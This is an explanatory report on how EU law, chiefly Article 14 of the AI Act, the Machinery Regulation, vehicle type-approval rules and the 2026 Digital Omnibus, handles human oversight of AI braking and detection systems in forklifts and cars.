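# Human oversight of AI in machinery and vehicles: in development or in the finished product

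## What do human oversight and product approval mean?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems, those in the categories that face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. Some of these systems are safety components of machines and vehicles, meaning parts that perform a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Machines and vehicles had their own safety laws long before the AI Act, and under those laws much of the checking happens before a product goes on sale. The AI Act's oversight rule concerns people who watch over a system while it works. Manufacturers, trade unions and digital-rights groups disagree about how to combine checks before sale with oversight during use when the AI has to act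 faster than a person can.

A forklift truck can brake by itself when someone walks into its path. Cameras film the area around the truck, software trained on pictures of people detects the person, and the control system applies the brakes. Automatic emergency braking is the equivalent in cars. In a December 2025 note, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs listed additional braking for pedestrians and cyclists among the features that EU vehicle law requires from July 2026. On a forklift with a seated operator, the software acts as a check on the operator by braking when they have failed to. People can in turn check the software during development, at approval, in operation, and across the fleet after sale.

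### Where a person can exercise control

Development-stage oversight means that engineers and managers at the manufacturer choose the pictures the software learns from, set the distance at which the truck must brake, review test results and decide whether to release the product. Each decision applies to every truck of the model, but the people who make it must imagine the warehouses where the trucks will run. If nobody thinks of workers who kneel to pick up a box, the pictures may not include any.

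Some approvals involve an outside examiner, someone who did not build the product. The examiner might push a dummy out from behind a rack in poor light and measure where the truck stops. This is ex-ante verification, which means checking how a system will behave before approving it, instead of supervising each decision in use. But a manufacturer who knows the test can design the product to pass it. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, warned in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that tests on known scenarios can lead to overfitting, where a system performs well on the test and worse elsewhere. It recommended that authorities keep updating the scenarios and randomise them.

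In operation, the person in the seat can stop the truck, switch it off or refuse to drive it. If the truck is driverless, a supervisor may watch it and several others from a control room. Both are forms of in-use oversight, which works for problems that develop slowly, such as a dirty camera or a truck that keeps braking for shadows. It works much less well for the braking decision itself. At 12 km/h a truck covers more than three metres in a second, so an operator who needs a second to notice that the software has missed someone may have no room left to stop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use emergency braking in a car as their example of an action too fast for real-time correction. They argue that people can still set its limits beforehand, for instance the sensitivity or the trigger distance.

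After sale, the manufacturer and the authorities can collect reports of accidents and near misses (in-service monitoring), and they can update the software or recall the product across the whole fleet. A near miss in one warehouse can then lead to a correction in all of them, though too late to prevent the first incident. The International Transport Forum recommended that authorities require reporting of safety-relevant incidents involving automated vehicles, together with figures on the distance covered and the surroundings. Ten failures to detect a pedestrian could indicate a very good or very bad system, depending on the distance covered.

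Discussions of human oversight "in training" often fail to separate development from approval, partly because people do several different jobs around a learning system. EBSCO, a publisher of reference databases, lists three: labelling the training data, tuning the model by scoring data, and validating its outputs. Someone who labels data for the forklift draws a box around each human figure in thousands of pictures. Even if every box is right, the software can still miss people, because the pictures left out a posture or because it learned to detect high-visibility vests instead of bodies. The labels alone would not reveal either fault, so somebody has to run the finished model on new cases and compare its output with what was really there. A manufacturer can do this in development and an outside examiner can repeat it at approval, but a large labelling staff is not evidence that either check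 took place.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

EU policy took much of its vocabulary for these arrangements from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which drafted ethics guidelines for the European Commission. The group published a first draft in December 2018 and delivered a revised text in March 2019, according to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A summary on a research-policy website, ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, gives the three approaches by which the group thought people could achieve oversight. The group defined them as follows:

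- Human in the loop: a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
- Human on the loop: people can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system while it operates.
- Human in command: people can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and can decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

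A human in the loop would have to confirm each time the forklift brakes, which would defeat the purpose. A human on the loop might be an engineer who changes the design, or a supervisor who watches the forklifts at work. The warehouse company is in command when it keeps the forklifts out of an aisle during shift changes.

The middle definition covers both the design office and the warehouse floor, so a manufacturer and a trade union can each say that they want a human on the loop and mean different people at different times. Baum and Laux found similar confusion around "in the loop", which researchers apply both to an annotator who labels examples and to a manager who can override a hiring recommendation. They propose to sort the cases by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the system produces no decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the system runs by default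 but the person can prevent, change or override what it does. A truck that waits for approval before each movement has a person in the loop. If the truck announces the movement and goes ahead unless someone vetoes it within a few seconds, that person is on the loop.

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and is in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Under this definition, oversight requires the power to intervene, but that power is not enough. An operator who clicks "approve" on everything can stop the system but does not oversee it.

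They also count setting limits in advance as corrective control if the limits concern a particular place of use and people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits during its working life. A choice that nobody can revisit counts as design. A warehouse safety manager who lengthens the braking distance after a near miss is therefore exercising control over the running system, while the engineer who permanently fixed the permitted range was designing it. The expert group's wording is broader and could cover the engineer's decision too, since it includes intervention in the design cycle. Whether development-stage decisions count as "human oversight" is therefore partly a question of definition, which accident statistics cannot settle.

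### The supervising driver and the passenger

In a car, the role of the person in the driver's seat depends on how much of the driving the system does. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Emergency braking alone is Level 0 because it acts only for a moment and the driver still does the driving. The system helps with either steering or speed at Level 1 and with both at Level 2, but the driver must watch the road constantly and correct the system when it errs. Both levels are driver assistance, and the driver is a switch in Baum and Laux's sense.

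The term "automated driving system" applies from Level 3 upwards. The International Transport Forum's glossary defines it as hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, even if only in set conditions, such as on motorways. At Level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must respond to a transition demand, which is the vehicle's request that the driver take back control within a set time. From Level 4 upwards the system needs no human help with the driving while those conditions hold, and the person is in effect a passenger. Level 5 systems are not limited to set conditions.

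The shift from driver to passenger also changes what an approval has to establish. Governments have traditionally tested and licensed drivers under one system and approved vehicles under another. The Forum concluded that neither system is adapted to automated vehicles, because the AI takes over tasks that used to be the driver's. If no one in the car is driving, the authority examining the vehicle has to ask questions that a driving examiner would once have asked.

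### How a machine gets to market

Forklifts and cars go through different procedures before they can be sold in the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, covers forklifts and replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. The regulation's central procedure is conformity assessment, the process of showing that a product meets the legal requirements.

The manufacturer begins with a risk assessment, in which it sets out how people will use the truck, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, and estimates how likely and how severe injuries would be. It must remove hazards through the design where it can, add protective measures against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings and training. It records the results in the technical documentation.

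Who checks the work depends on the product. For most machines the manufacturer does so itself, a procedure called internal production control. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions in two parts:

- Part B includes devices for detecting people. Their manufacturer may assess them itself only if it has followed harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that a state has designated to carry out third-party assessments.
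- Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". For these a notified body is compulsory. Lawyers and manufacturers dispute whether the phrase covers software that stopped learning before sale.

An ordinary forklift that lifts only goods is on neither list. If its built-in braking software falls under Part A, the notified body examines that system, and the manufacturer still assesses the rest of the truck.

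A notified body can examine a specimen of the design, after which the manufacturer ensures that production matches it. It can also assess and supervise the manufacturer's whole quality system, or inspect one individual machine. In every case, the manufacturer takes final responsibility for the product's compliance by drawing up and signing the EU declaration of conformity. It then affixes the CE marking, followed by the notified body's number if one took part. No public authority signs anything before the truck goes on sale. A European Union law of July 2026 changed how the AI Act applies to machinery but left these routes unchanged.

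The manufacturer must keep the technical file for at least ten years after the sale. National authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance. The truck's control system must record each version of safety software installed after the sale and keep that record for five years after the upload. A manufacturer with reason to believe that a truck breaks the rules must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the authorities if it presents a risk. Authorities can also order a recall if they find that a machine endangers people, even if it meets every requirement.

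### How a vehicle gets to market

Cars need an authority's consent before they can be sold. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the manufacturer applies for type approval, an authority's certification that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the rules. For each type, the manufacturer may apply to only one authority in one member state, and it must declare that no other authority has refused or withdrawn approval. These requirements stop a manufacturer from taking a rejected car to a more lenient country.

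The manufacturer submits a folder of drawings, data and descriptions with its application. A technical service, a testing organisation designated by the authority, then carries out tests and inspections. For a whole car, the manufacturer can collect separate approvals for systems such as the brakes and present them together. The authority and the technical service are entitled to any access to the vehicle's software and algorithms that they consider necessary. They can also ask for documents on how the manufacturer developed a system, so they can examine its development as well as test the finished product. The regulation forbids designs that make a vehicle comply under test but break the rules in normal driving.

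The authority issues the type-approval certificate if the type passes and the manufacturer has shown that its factories will keep building cars that match it. The authority must refuse if it finds a serious risk to safety, even if the type meets every written requirement. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds, stating that the car matches the approved type. A forklift's declaration of conformity also comes from the manufacturer, but the car's certificate is based on an approval from a public authority. One approval is generally valid throughout the EU.

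Market surveillance authorities, which must work independently of the approval authorities, continue to test vehicles after they are sold. Each member state must carry out at least one test for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered there in the previous year, and never fewer than five, so a country with two million registrations must carry out at least 50. The Commission also runs its own tests and may not assign them to the technical service that did the original ones. A manufacturer whose vehicles do not conform must immediately correct, withdraw or recall them and inform the authority that approved the type. That authority must review an approval when it learns of a suspected serious risk, and can withdraw the approval.

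## What does the AI Act's oversight rule ask of a finished product?

Manufacturers and authorities use approval, conformity assessment and market surveillance to establish that a car or a forklift is safe. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires that the people around the product be able to oversee its AI while the product is in use. The article applies directly to some products, and to others, including cars, only through their own product laws. In both cases, the dispute starts from the article's wording.

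The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, such as the company that runs the warehouse. People who use a system for purely personal purposes are not deployers.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

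The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes from that month's amending law.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that natural persons (human beings, as distinct from companies) can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". Engineers do this work before the sale, but it succeeds only if people can oversee the product afterwards. A forklift whose display stays green after a camera has failed would be hard to defend under this paragraph, however carefully its makers had trained the software.

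Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The paragraph mentions in particular the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, conclude that the requirements are cumulative, so a provider cannot make up for poor oversight with good training data. They worked from the provisional agreement of early 2024, but the final text has the same structure.

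Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a warning that a camera is dirty and specify that the deployer have a trained supervisor test the brakes at the start of each shift. Griesel and Matschak point out that the deployer depends on the provider, because a supervisor cannot make up for a control that the provider left out or built badly.

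Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies. A forklift operator might need to know that the software detects kneeling people less reliably than standing ones.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An operator who has seen the truck brake correctly a thousand times may stop looking.
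- Interpret the output correctly. If the tone for a blocked camera sounds like the tone for a pedestrian, the operator may misread both.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A truck carrying a raised load might have to slow down gradually, because a sudden stop could tip it over.

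Paragraph 5 covers only remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The paragraph does not apply to braking software, but it shows how lawmakers wrote the rule when they wanted people to confirm a result before anyone acted on it.

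### The deployer's duties and the recital

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current text. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system on the basis of those instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. An employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before it introduces a high-risk system at the workplace.

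Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures. The manufacturer therefore decides much of what the warehouse company's supervisors will do, though the company remains free to organise its own staff. Griesel and Matschak note that the Act does not specify how many qualified people a deployer needs or whether the deployer may outsource the task. The Act sets no numerical limit that would prevent a warehouse from having one supervisor for thirty driverless trucks, so an inspector would have to judge whether one person can effectively oversee that many.

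The division of duties suits a warehouse better than a private car. If vehicle law copied both articles unchanged, Article 26 would bind a taxi company but not a family driving its own car. In the family's car, no employer would choose or train the overseer, so oversight would depend on the car's design and on whatever traffic law requires of drivers.

The aim is explained in the Act's preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. Under this one, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in operating limits it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. The system should also have mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". The recital opens by referring to people overseeing the system's functioning and addressing its effects over the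 whole lifecycle, which is broader than the period of use in paragraph 1.

### How the wording changed between 2021 and 2024

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. National governments agreed their common position on 6 December 2022 (Council of the EU, *Council of EU*, 2022), and Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023. The European Union's record of those amendments shows the Commission's and Parliament's versions side by side. Negotiators drew on both versions for the final text of June 2024.

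| Point | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | People effectively oversee it in proportion to its risks, and can investigate after an incident | Same as 2021 |
| Scale of measures | No general clause, but abilities "as appropriate to the circumstances" | Depends on specific risks, level of automation and context | Depends on risks, level of autonomy and context; abilities "as appropriate and proportionate" |
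| Overseer's understanding | "Fully understand" capacities and limitations | "Sufficiently understand" the relevant ones | "Properly understand" the relevant ones |
| Stop control | "Stop" button or similar procedure | Halt in a safe state, unless human interference would increase risks or harm performance | Halt in a safe state, with no express exception |
| Overseer's competence and authority | In the preamble | Partly in Article 14 itself | In Article 26, as a duty of the deployer |

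The change from "fully" to "properly" made the rule more realistic. Nobody fully understands a large neural network, and an operator can supervise a forklift without knowing how each layer of its software works. The operator needs to know when the detection is likely to fail.

Parliament's exception to the stop control would have mattered more to makers of fast-acting machines. The amendment would have lifted the requirement where "human interference increases the risks" or would worsen the system's performance, judged against the state of the art. A manufacturer could have argued that the exception covered a driver who cancels emergency braking at the last moment. The negotiators left the exception out. Griesel and Matschak find the omission hard to understand, noting that it could be fatal to switch off a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation.

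The omission does not prove that lawmakers wanted a stop control whatever the danger. They kept the condition that the system must halt in a safe state, and they required the whole list of abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". They may have thought these qualifications made a separate exception unnecessary. A manufacturer can still argue that a particular way of stopping is unsafe, but it can no longer rely on an explicit sentence that would have settled the matter in its favour.

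### Continuous watching, intervention or a stop button

The AI Act's text gives some support to each of three ways to supervise a driverless forklift on a night shift. A supervisor could watch it constantly, be on call to respond to alerts, or sit in another city with a button that halts it.

The best evidence that the Act requires continuous watching is that Article 14 refers to the period in which systems are in use and requires that people can monitor their operation. Article 26 also directly requires deployers to monitor. But Article 14 is about what people can do. Parliament's version would have removed the word "can" from paragraph 1, and the final text restored it. Deployers monitor according to the provider's instructions, which might prescribe an hourly check of the alerts. Griesel and Matschak conclude that the legislation leaves open whether oversight must take place in real time.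 They also find no general requirement that a person validate an output before it takes effect, although the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI had listed this as a possible measure.

The wording much more closely fits an ability to intervene when needed. Paragraph 4 covers overriding, reversing and interrupting, and under the recital the overseer decides whether and when to act. The manufacturer must still do a good deal, since paragraph 1 requires effective oversight. If an alert reaches the supervisor half a second before a collision, the supervisor has too little time to intervene effectively. The supervisor must learn of the problem early enough, understand it and have a control that works.

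Emergency braking is a hard case under this reading, because people can take a faulty system out of service but cannot correct a single missed detection in time. Whether that is enough depends on what people must be able to oversee. Paragraph 1 refers to the system, which suggests that control over its operation during a shift could suffice. Paragraph 4 refers to overriding or reversing the output "in any particular situation", which suggests that people must be able to oversee individual decisions. A manufacturer could argue from the qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" that a last-second override is inappropriate for this function. The qualification gives much less support to a design in which nobody can switch the function off or find out that it has failed.

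Article 14 does not specify where the overseer must be, and a "similar procedure" to a stop button could include a command sent over a network, so the human overseer can be in another city. But stopping is only one of the abilities in paragraph 4. Someone with a stop button but no camera view, status information or training cannot monitor the truck or interpret its output, and will not know when to press the button. The manufacturer would also have to plan for a lost connection, since a stop command that never arrives cannot bring the truck to a safe state.

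The best reading of the text is that, where human action can reduce a risk, a suitably informed person, nearby or remote, must be able to intervene in time to do so. For some systems, such as driver assistance, this will require that person's constant attention.

### Could oversight take place entirely in development?

Germany's car industry has objected to the rule's focus on oversight while a product is in use, and some manufacturers would prefer people to exercise judgement during design, training and pre-approval checks. The AI Act already regulates that work in detail, mostly outside Article 14.

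Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and add controls for those it cannot eliminate. Before sale, it must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has set in advance. For the forklift, engineers might have to set a maximum acceptable rate of missed pedestrians before they see the test results, which makes it harder to loosen the limit if the forklift performs poorly.

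Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system, and the provider must look for gaps. If the pictures contain no kneeling warehouse workers, the failure falls under this article. Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

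Article 17 requires the product's provider to have written procedures for controlling and verifying the design, handling data, and testing before, during and after development. The provider must also set out which managers and staff are responsible for what. These requirements cover the human decisions that an advocate of oversight during development would want to secure.

Article 14 would add almost nothing to the other articles if human oversight meant only that competent people made these decisions well, and lawyers normally prefer a reading that gives each provision some effect. Paragraph 2 supports such a reading because it directs oversight at risks that persist after the provider has complied with the other requirements. Griesel and Matschak compare the Act with the expert group's older vocabulary and reach a similar conclusion. They find that the Act did not adopt approaches aimed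 exclusively at the design stage, although providers must prepare for oversight during design.

The opposing argument starts from proportionality. Paragraph 3 allows oversight to consist entirely of measures that the provider builds in, and ties their extent to the system's autonomy and context. A manufacturer can argue that for a function that acts within milliseconds, the only useful oversight is limits that engineers set beforehand. Recital 73 supports this argument by counting built-in operating limits among the oversight measures. The 2020 White Paper also treated limits set at the design stage as a form of oversight, though in its example the system would hand the decision to a person when it reached the limit. The expert group thought that more extensive testing could compensate for less human oversight.

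This argument justifies greatly reducing what the overseer of a fast system must do moment by moment, but not removing the overseer. The proportionality clause applies to the oversight measures, not to the basic duty in paragraph 1. Parliament had proposed putting proportionality in paragraph 1, but the negotiators moved it to paragraph 3. The reference to autonomy can also count against the manufacturer, because Griesel and Matschak expect oversight requirements to rise as automation increases. They also argue that there should be little room for leniency, since Article 14 applies only to systems that the law already classes as high-risk. They consider it unsettled whether a provider that exceeds the Act's other requirements may do less on oversight.

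The July 2026 amendments created a separate way to relax the rule for certain products. Specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 may be limited where a product law in Section A of the Act's Annex I, one of the annex's two lists of product laws, gives equal or better protection. The Commission must define these cases by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts, which are binding rules it adopts under powers granted by legislation. The limits must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. Lawmakers would have had less need for this procedure if the proportionality clause already let a manufacturer replace one requirement with another on its own judgement.

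### The draft standard and Spain's guide

Manufacturers usually work from harmonised standards rather than the text of a law. These are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to such a standard, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Griesel and Matschak therefore expect most providers to follow the standards, so that they don't have to interpret the Act themselves and defend their interpretation. However, they doubt that one standard can suit very different kinds of high-risk system.

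The draft standard for Article 14 is prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), listed it as still under development on 10 December 2025. Until a standard is in place, manufacturers have to decide for themselves what counts as effective oversight, and assessors have to decide how to check it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the choice as one between simple checklists that may not work and costly experiments with real overseers.

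AESIA wrote its guide to help companies in the meantime. The guide came out of Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which companies try out compliance with the new rules. It is not legally binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the 2026 amendments were adopted.

The agency's advice is stricter than the text of Article 14. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends a human in the loop, where a person validates each action before it takes effect. It does not particularly recommend having people review and reverse actions afterwards, because some harm is hard to undo. Whichever arrangement the deployer chooses, there must be a way to deactivate the system immediately, and a person must hold ultimate responsibility. The system should also record what it proposed or did and what the person finally decided.

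AESIA illustrates this advice with a system that helps officials award social aid and with a smart insulin pump. The pump's software proposes the next dose. A doctor has time to look at the blood values before approving or adjusting the dose, and the patient then fills the pump. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, so a forklift manufacturer should not treat the recommendation as law. The guide also leaves the choice of autonomy level to the deployer. A hospital or benefits office can reasonably make that choice, but a car buyer cannot choose how much supervision the car's automation needs, because the manufacturer has settled that before approval.

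The guide's most transferable suggestion is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether its overseers notice. In the insulin example, the software proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor should reject it and enter the right one. The provider would build the mode, and the deployer would use it before launch and in staff training. They would use it only in a test environment, because a planted error in real use could cause an accident. A warehouse company could make the truck's software ignore a dummy on a closed course and record how many operators brake in time.

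## Which machines and vehicles does the rule bind after the changes of 2026?

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind the maker of any car, forklift or medical device. It will apply directly to many medical devices from 2 August 2028. Makers of cars and machinery will have to meet its requirements only once the European Commission has written them into vehicle and machinery law. The treatment differs because the safety laws for these products appear in different parts of Annex I of the AI Act.

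### Section A and Section B

Section A of the annex now contains eleven product laws, including those on toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. Section B contains nine, which cover cars, motorcycles, tractors, trains, ships' equipment, aircraft and machinery. According to its heading, Section A is for laws that follow the New Legislative Framework, the EU's standard model for products with the CE marking. Section B is for other laws, and many of the products they cover need an authority's approval before sale. Machinery moved from Section A to Section B in July 2026. It still carries the CE marking and, unlike many Section B products, needs no authority's approval.

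Under Article 6(1), AI in these products is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the product law requires an outside assessment. Emergency braking in a car meets both conditions, because cars need type approval. For a forklift, the classification may depend on how the dispute over "self-evolving behaviour" is resolved. If that phrase does not cover software that stopped learning before sale, the forklift's braking software may not need a notified body and could then fall outside the high-risk category.

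Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in Section B products from most of the Act. Only the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mainly amend other laws and deal with transition and review, still apply. Article 14 does not apply directly, and neither do the requirements on data and risk management, the deployer's duties in Article 26 or the Act's fines. If drivers cannot tell when a car's lane-keeping has switched itself off, an authority that wants to act against the manufacturer must therefore use vehicle law.

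### What "take into account" requires

Articles 102 to 109 of the AI Act each insert a sentence into one of the older Section B laws. Article 107 amends the type-approval regulation, and Article 109 amends a 2019 regulation on vehicle safety that also covers automated vehicles. Under the inserted sentences, the Commission must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15) when it adopts certain detailed rules about AI safety components. Those requirements include human oversight but not the deployer's duties.

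The sentence applies only when the Commission writes a rule, and it sets no deadline for writing one. It also covers only the powers lawmakers attached it to. In 2026 they had to add it to seven more articles of the EU's aviation regulation, because the original Act left out some of the powers under which the Commission might regulate AI in aircraft.

When the sentence does apply, the Commission must consider each requirement and would probably have to explain any omission, since EU acts must state their reasons. But it can adapt a requirement to the sector. The recital on the aviation changes refers to the sector's "technical and regulatory specificities" and to leaving its existing approval system alone. Lawmakers could also have used a stronger phrase, since elsewhere the same law requires the Commission to take "utmost account" of an advisory board's opinion. The Commission could reasonably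 conclude that a stop button makes no sense for emergency braking, but it would find it much harder to justify rules on AI-based driver assistance that ignored human oversight entirely.

No vehicle rule appears to have gone through this exercise yet. The Commission adopted its rules for approving fully automated vehicles in August 2022, almost two years before the AI Act became law, and the duty to take the Act into account has applied only since 27 July 2026. In a recital they adopted that month, lawmakers still expected the Section B laws to incorporate matching requirements "in due course". Vehicle rules can still demand a good deal of oversight, but for road safety rather than because of Article 14.

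### How machinery moved to Section B

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a different section. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text in full.

The Commission proposed the amending law on 19 November 2025, according to a summary by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026). The original proposal would have amended the AI Act and the aviation regulation but not the Machinery Regulation, so machinery's move to Section B was added during the negotiations. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026 and reached a deal with the Council, which represents national governments, on 7 May. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June.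 The outcome looks like a compromise, since machinery went to Section B while the other eleven laws stayed in Section A, with a new procedure for relaxing overlapping requirements.

The VDMA, a German association of machinery makers, and the BDI, Germany's main industry federation, had objected to double regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note by a French organisation that works on occupational risks, gives examples of AI that both laws could have covered, including an anti-collision device and a camera system that detects people. The maker of such a device would have had to work through two sets of requirements, with different definitions and standards. This would have been a real burden for a small manufacturer, especially as the AI standards are late.

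EUROGIP also expects the change to spare manufacturers a separate conformity assessment under each law. This benefit is probably smaller than it sounds, because Article 43 of the AI Act already makes the AI requirements part of the assessment under the product law for Section A products. The omnibus is also inconsistent about whether there was any duplication to remove. Recital 37 describes the Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", and points to three provisions that let companies combine their risk and quality procedures. But Recital 42 justifies moving machinery by saying that the two laws "might lead to overlaps". It refers to the specific nature of the machinery sector but does not explain how machinery differs from, say, lifts.

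European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, opposed the move because it feared that safeguards would be weakened when they were transferred into product law. Ståhl and Romani (2026) make a similar case on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, arguing that the Act already had ways to prevent duplication and that nobody yet knows how each of its requirements will appear in machinery law. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, but the omnibus gives the Commission power to add only "health and safety requirements" to the Machinery Regulation, so a protection against discrimination that doesn't concern health or safety may not fit.

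The human oversight requirement seems to have moved along with all the others. The omnibus does not amend Article 14, and neither its articles nor its 47 recitals mention human oversight by name. The recital on machinery cites overlap and simplification as reasons for the change. It does not address the objection that people cannot usefully supervise a machine that acts faster than they can, although removing Article 14's direct effect gives manufacturers part of what those who raise that objection want.

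The amendment to Article 4 does affect the people who oversee AI. The article used to require companies to ensure that staff who operate AI had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use it sensibly. Companies must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Where Article 26 applies, the stricter duty to assign competent and trained overseers remains.

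### What the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation

For machinery, the omnibus gives the Commission a much firmer instruction than "take into account". The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which lists the essential health and safety requirements. The additions must ensure that the relevant requirements of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act "are reflected", and the level of protection must be consistent with that Act. They must also cover the provider's quality management, record-keeping, monitoring of products after sale, and reporting of serious incidents.

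The words "relevant" and "reflected" still leave the Commission some discretion. It can leave out Article 14's paragraph on remote biometric identification, and it could adapt the stop control to machines that are dangerous to halt suddenly. It could hardly drop human oversight and still claim a consistent level of protection. It is less clear whether it could let a manufacturer satisfy the requirement entirely through built-in limits. Doing so would settle, for machinery, a point that the wording of Article 14 leaves open to argument.

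Article 26 is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over, and under Article 2(2) it does not apply to Section B products. The warehouse company will therefore have no duty under the AI Act to give the forklift's overseers proper training and authority, or to tell workers about the system before introducing it. The Machinery Regulation is unlikely to impose these duties, since it mainly regulates the companies that make and sell machines. Employers still have duties under general workplace-safety law. Article 2(11) of the AI Act also allows member states and collective agreements to set rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act shows.

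The AI Act could still apply to the warehouse company if the forklift's cameras also scored how well each operator drives. The scoring system would probably be high-risk under Annex III, which covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers. Articles 14 and 26 would then apply to the scoring from 2 December 2027, while the braking software would fall under machinery law. The company could therefore have a stricter legal duty to oversee the scoring than the braking.

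The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the Act's high-risk requirements begin to apply to Section A products. Ståhl and Romani write that the Act's obligations "no longer apply" to AI safety components in machinery, but those obligations had not yet started to apply. The omnibus postponed them for all Annex I products, so machinery faces no extra delay if the Commission adopts the delegated acts on time. If the Commission is late, the requirements will not take effect for machinery until it acts, whereas Article 14 will apply to lifts and medical devices without any further decision.

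The practical deadline is earlier than August 2028, because Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and either can extend that period by two months. To be safe, the Commission would have to send them the act by about the start of April 2028. Manufacturers would need it well before then, because they may have to redesign a display or control and then have a notified body examine it.

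Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. If a high-risk system complies with the relevant AI Act standards, the law presumes that it meets the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. This will help manufacturers that want to start designing early, but the presumption will have little effect until the delegated act creates those requirements. Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create a protection that the law does not contain.

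The other weakness is that the standards are late, which the omnibus gives as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November for more transparency about how standards bodies develop the standards. The draft on human oversight could shape forklift design for years, so it matters whether trade unions and safety specialists can follow the work.

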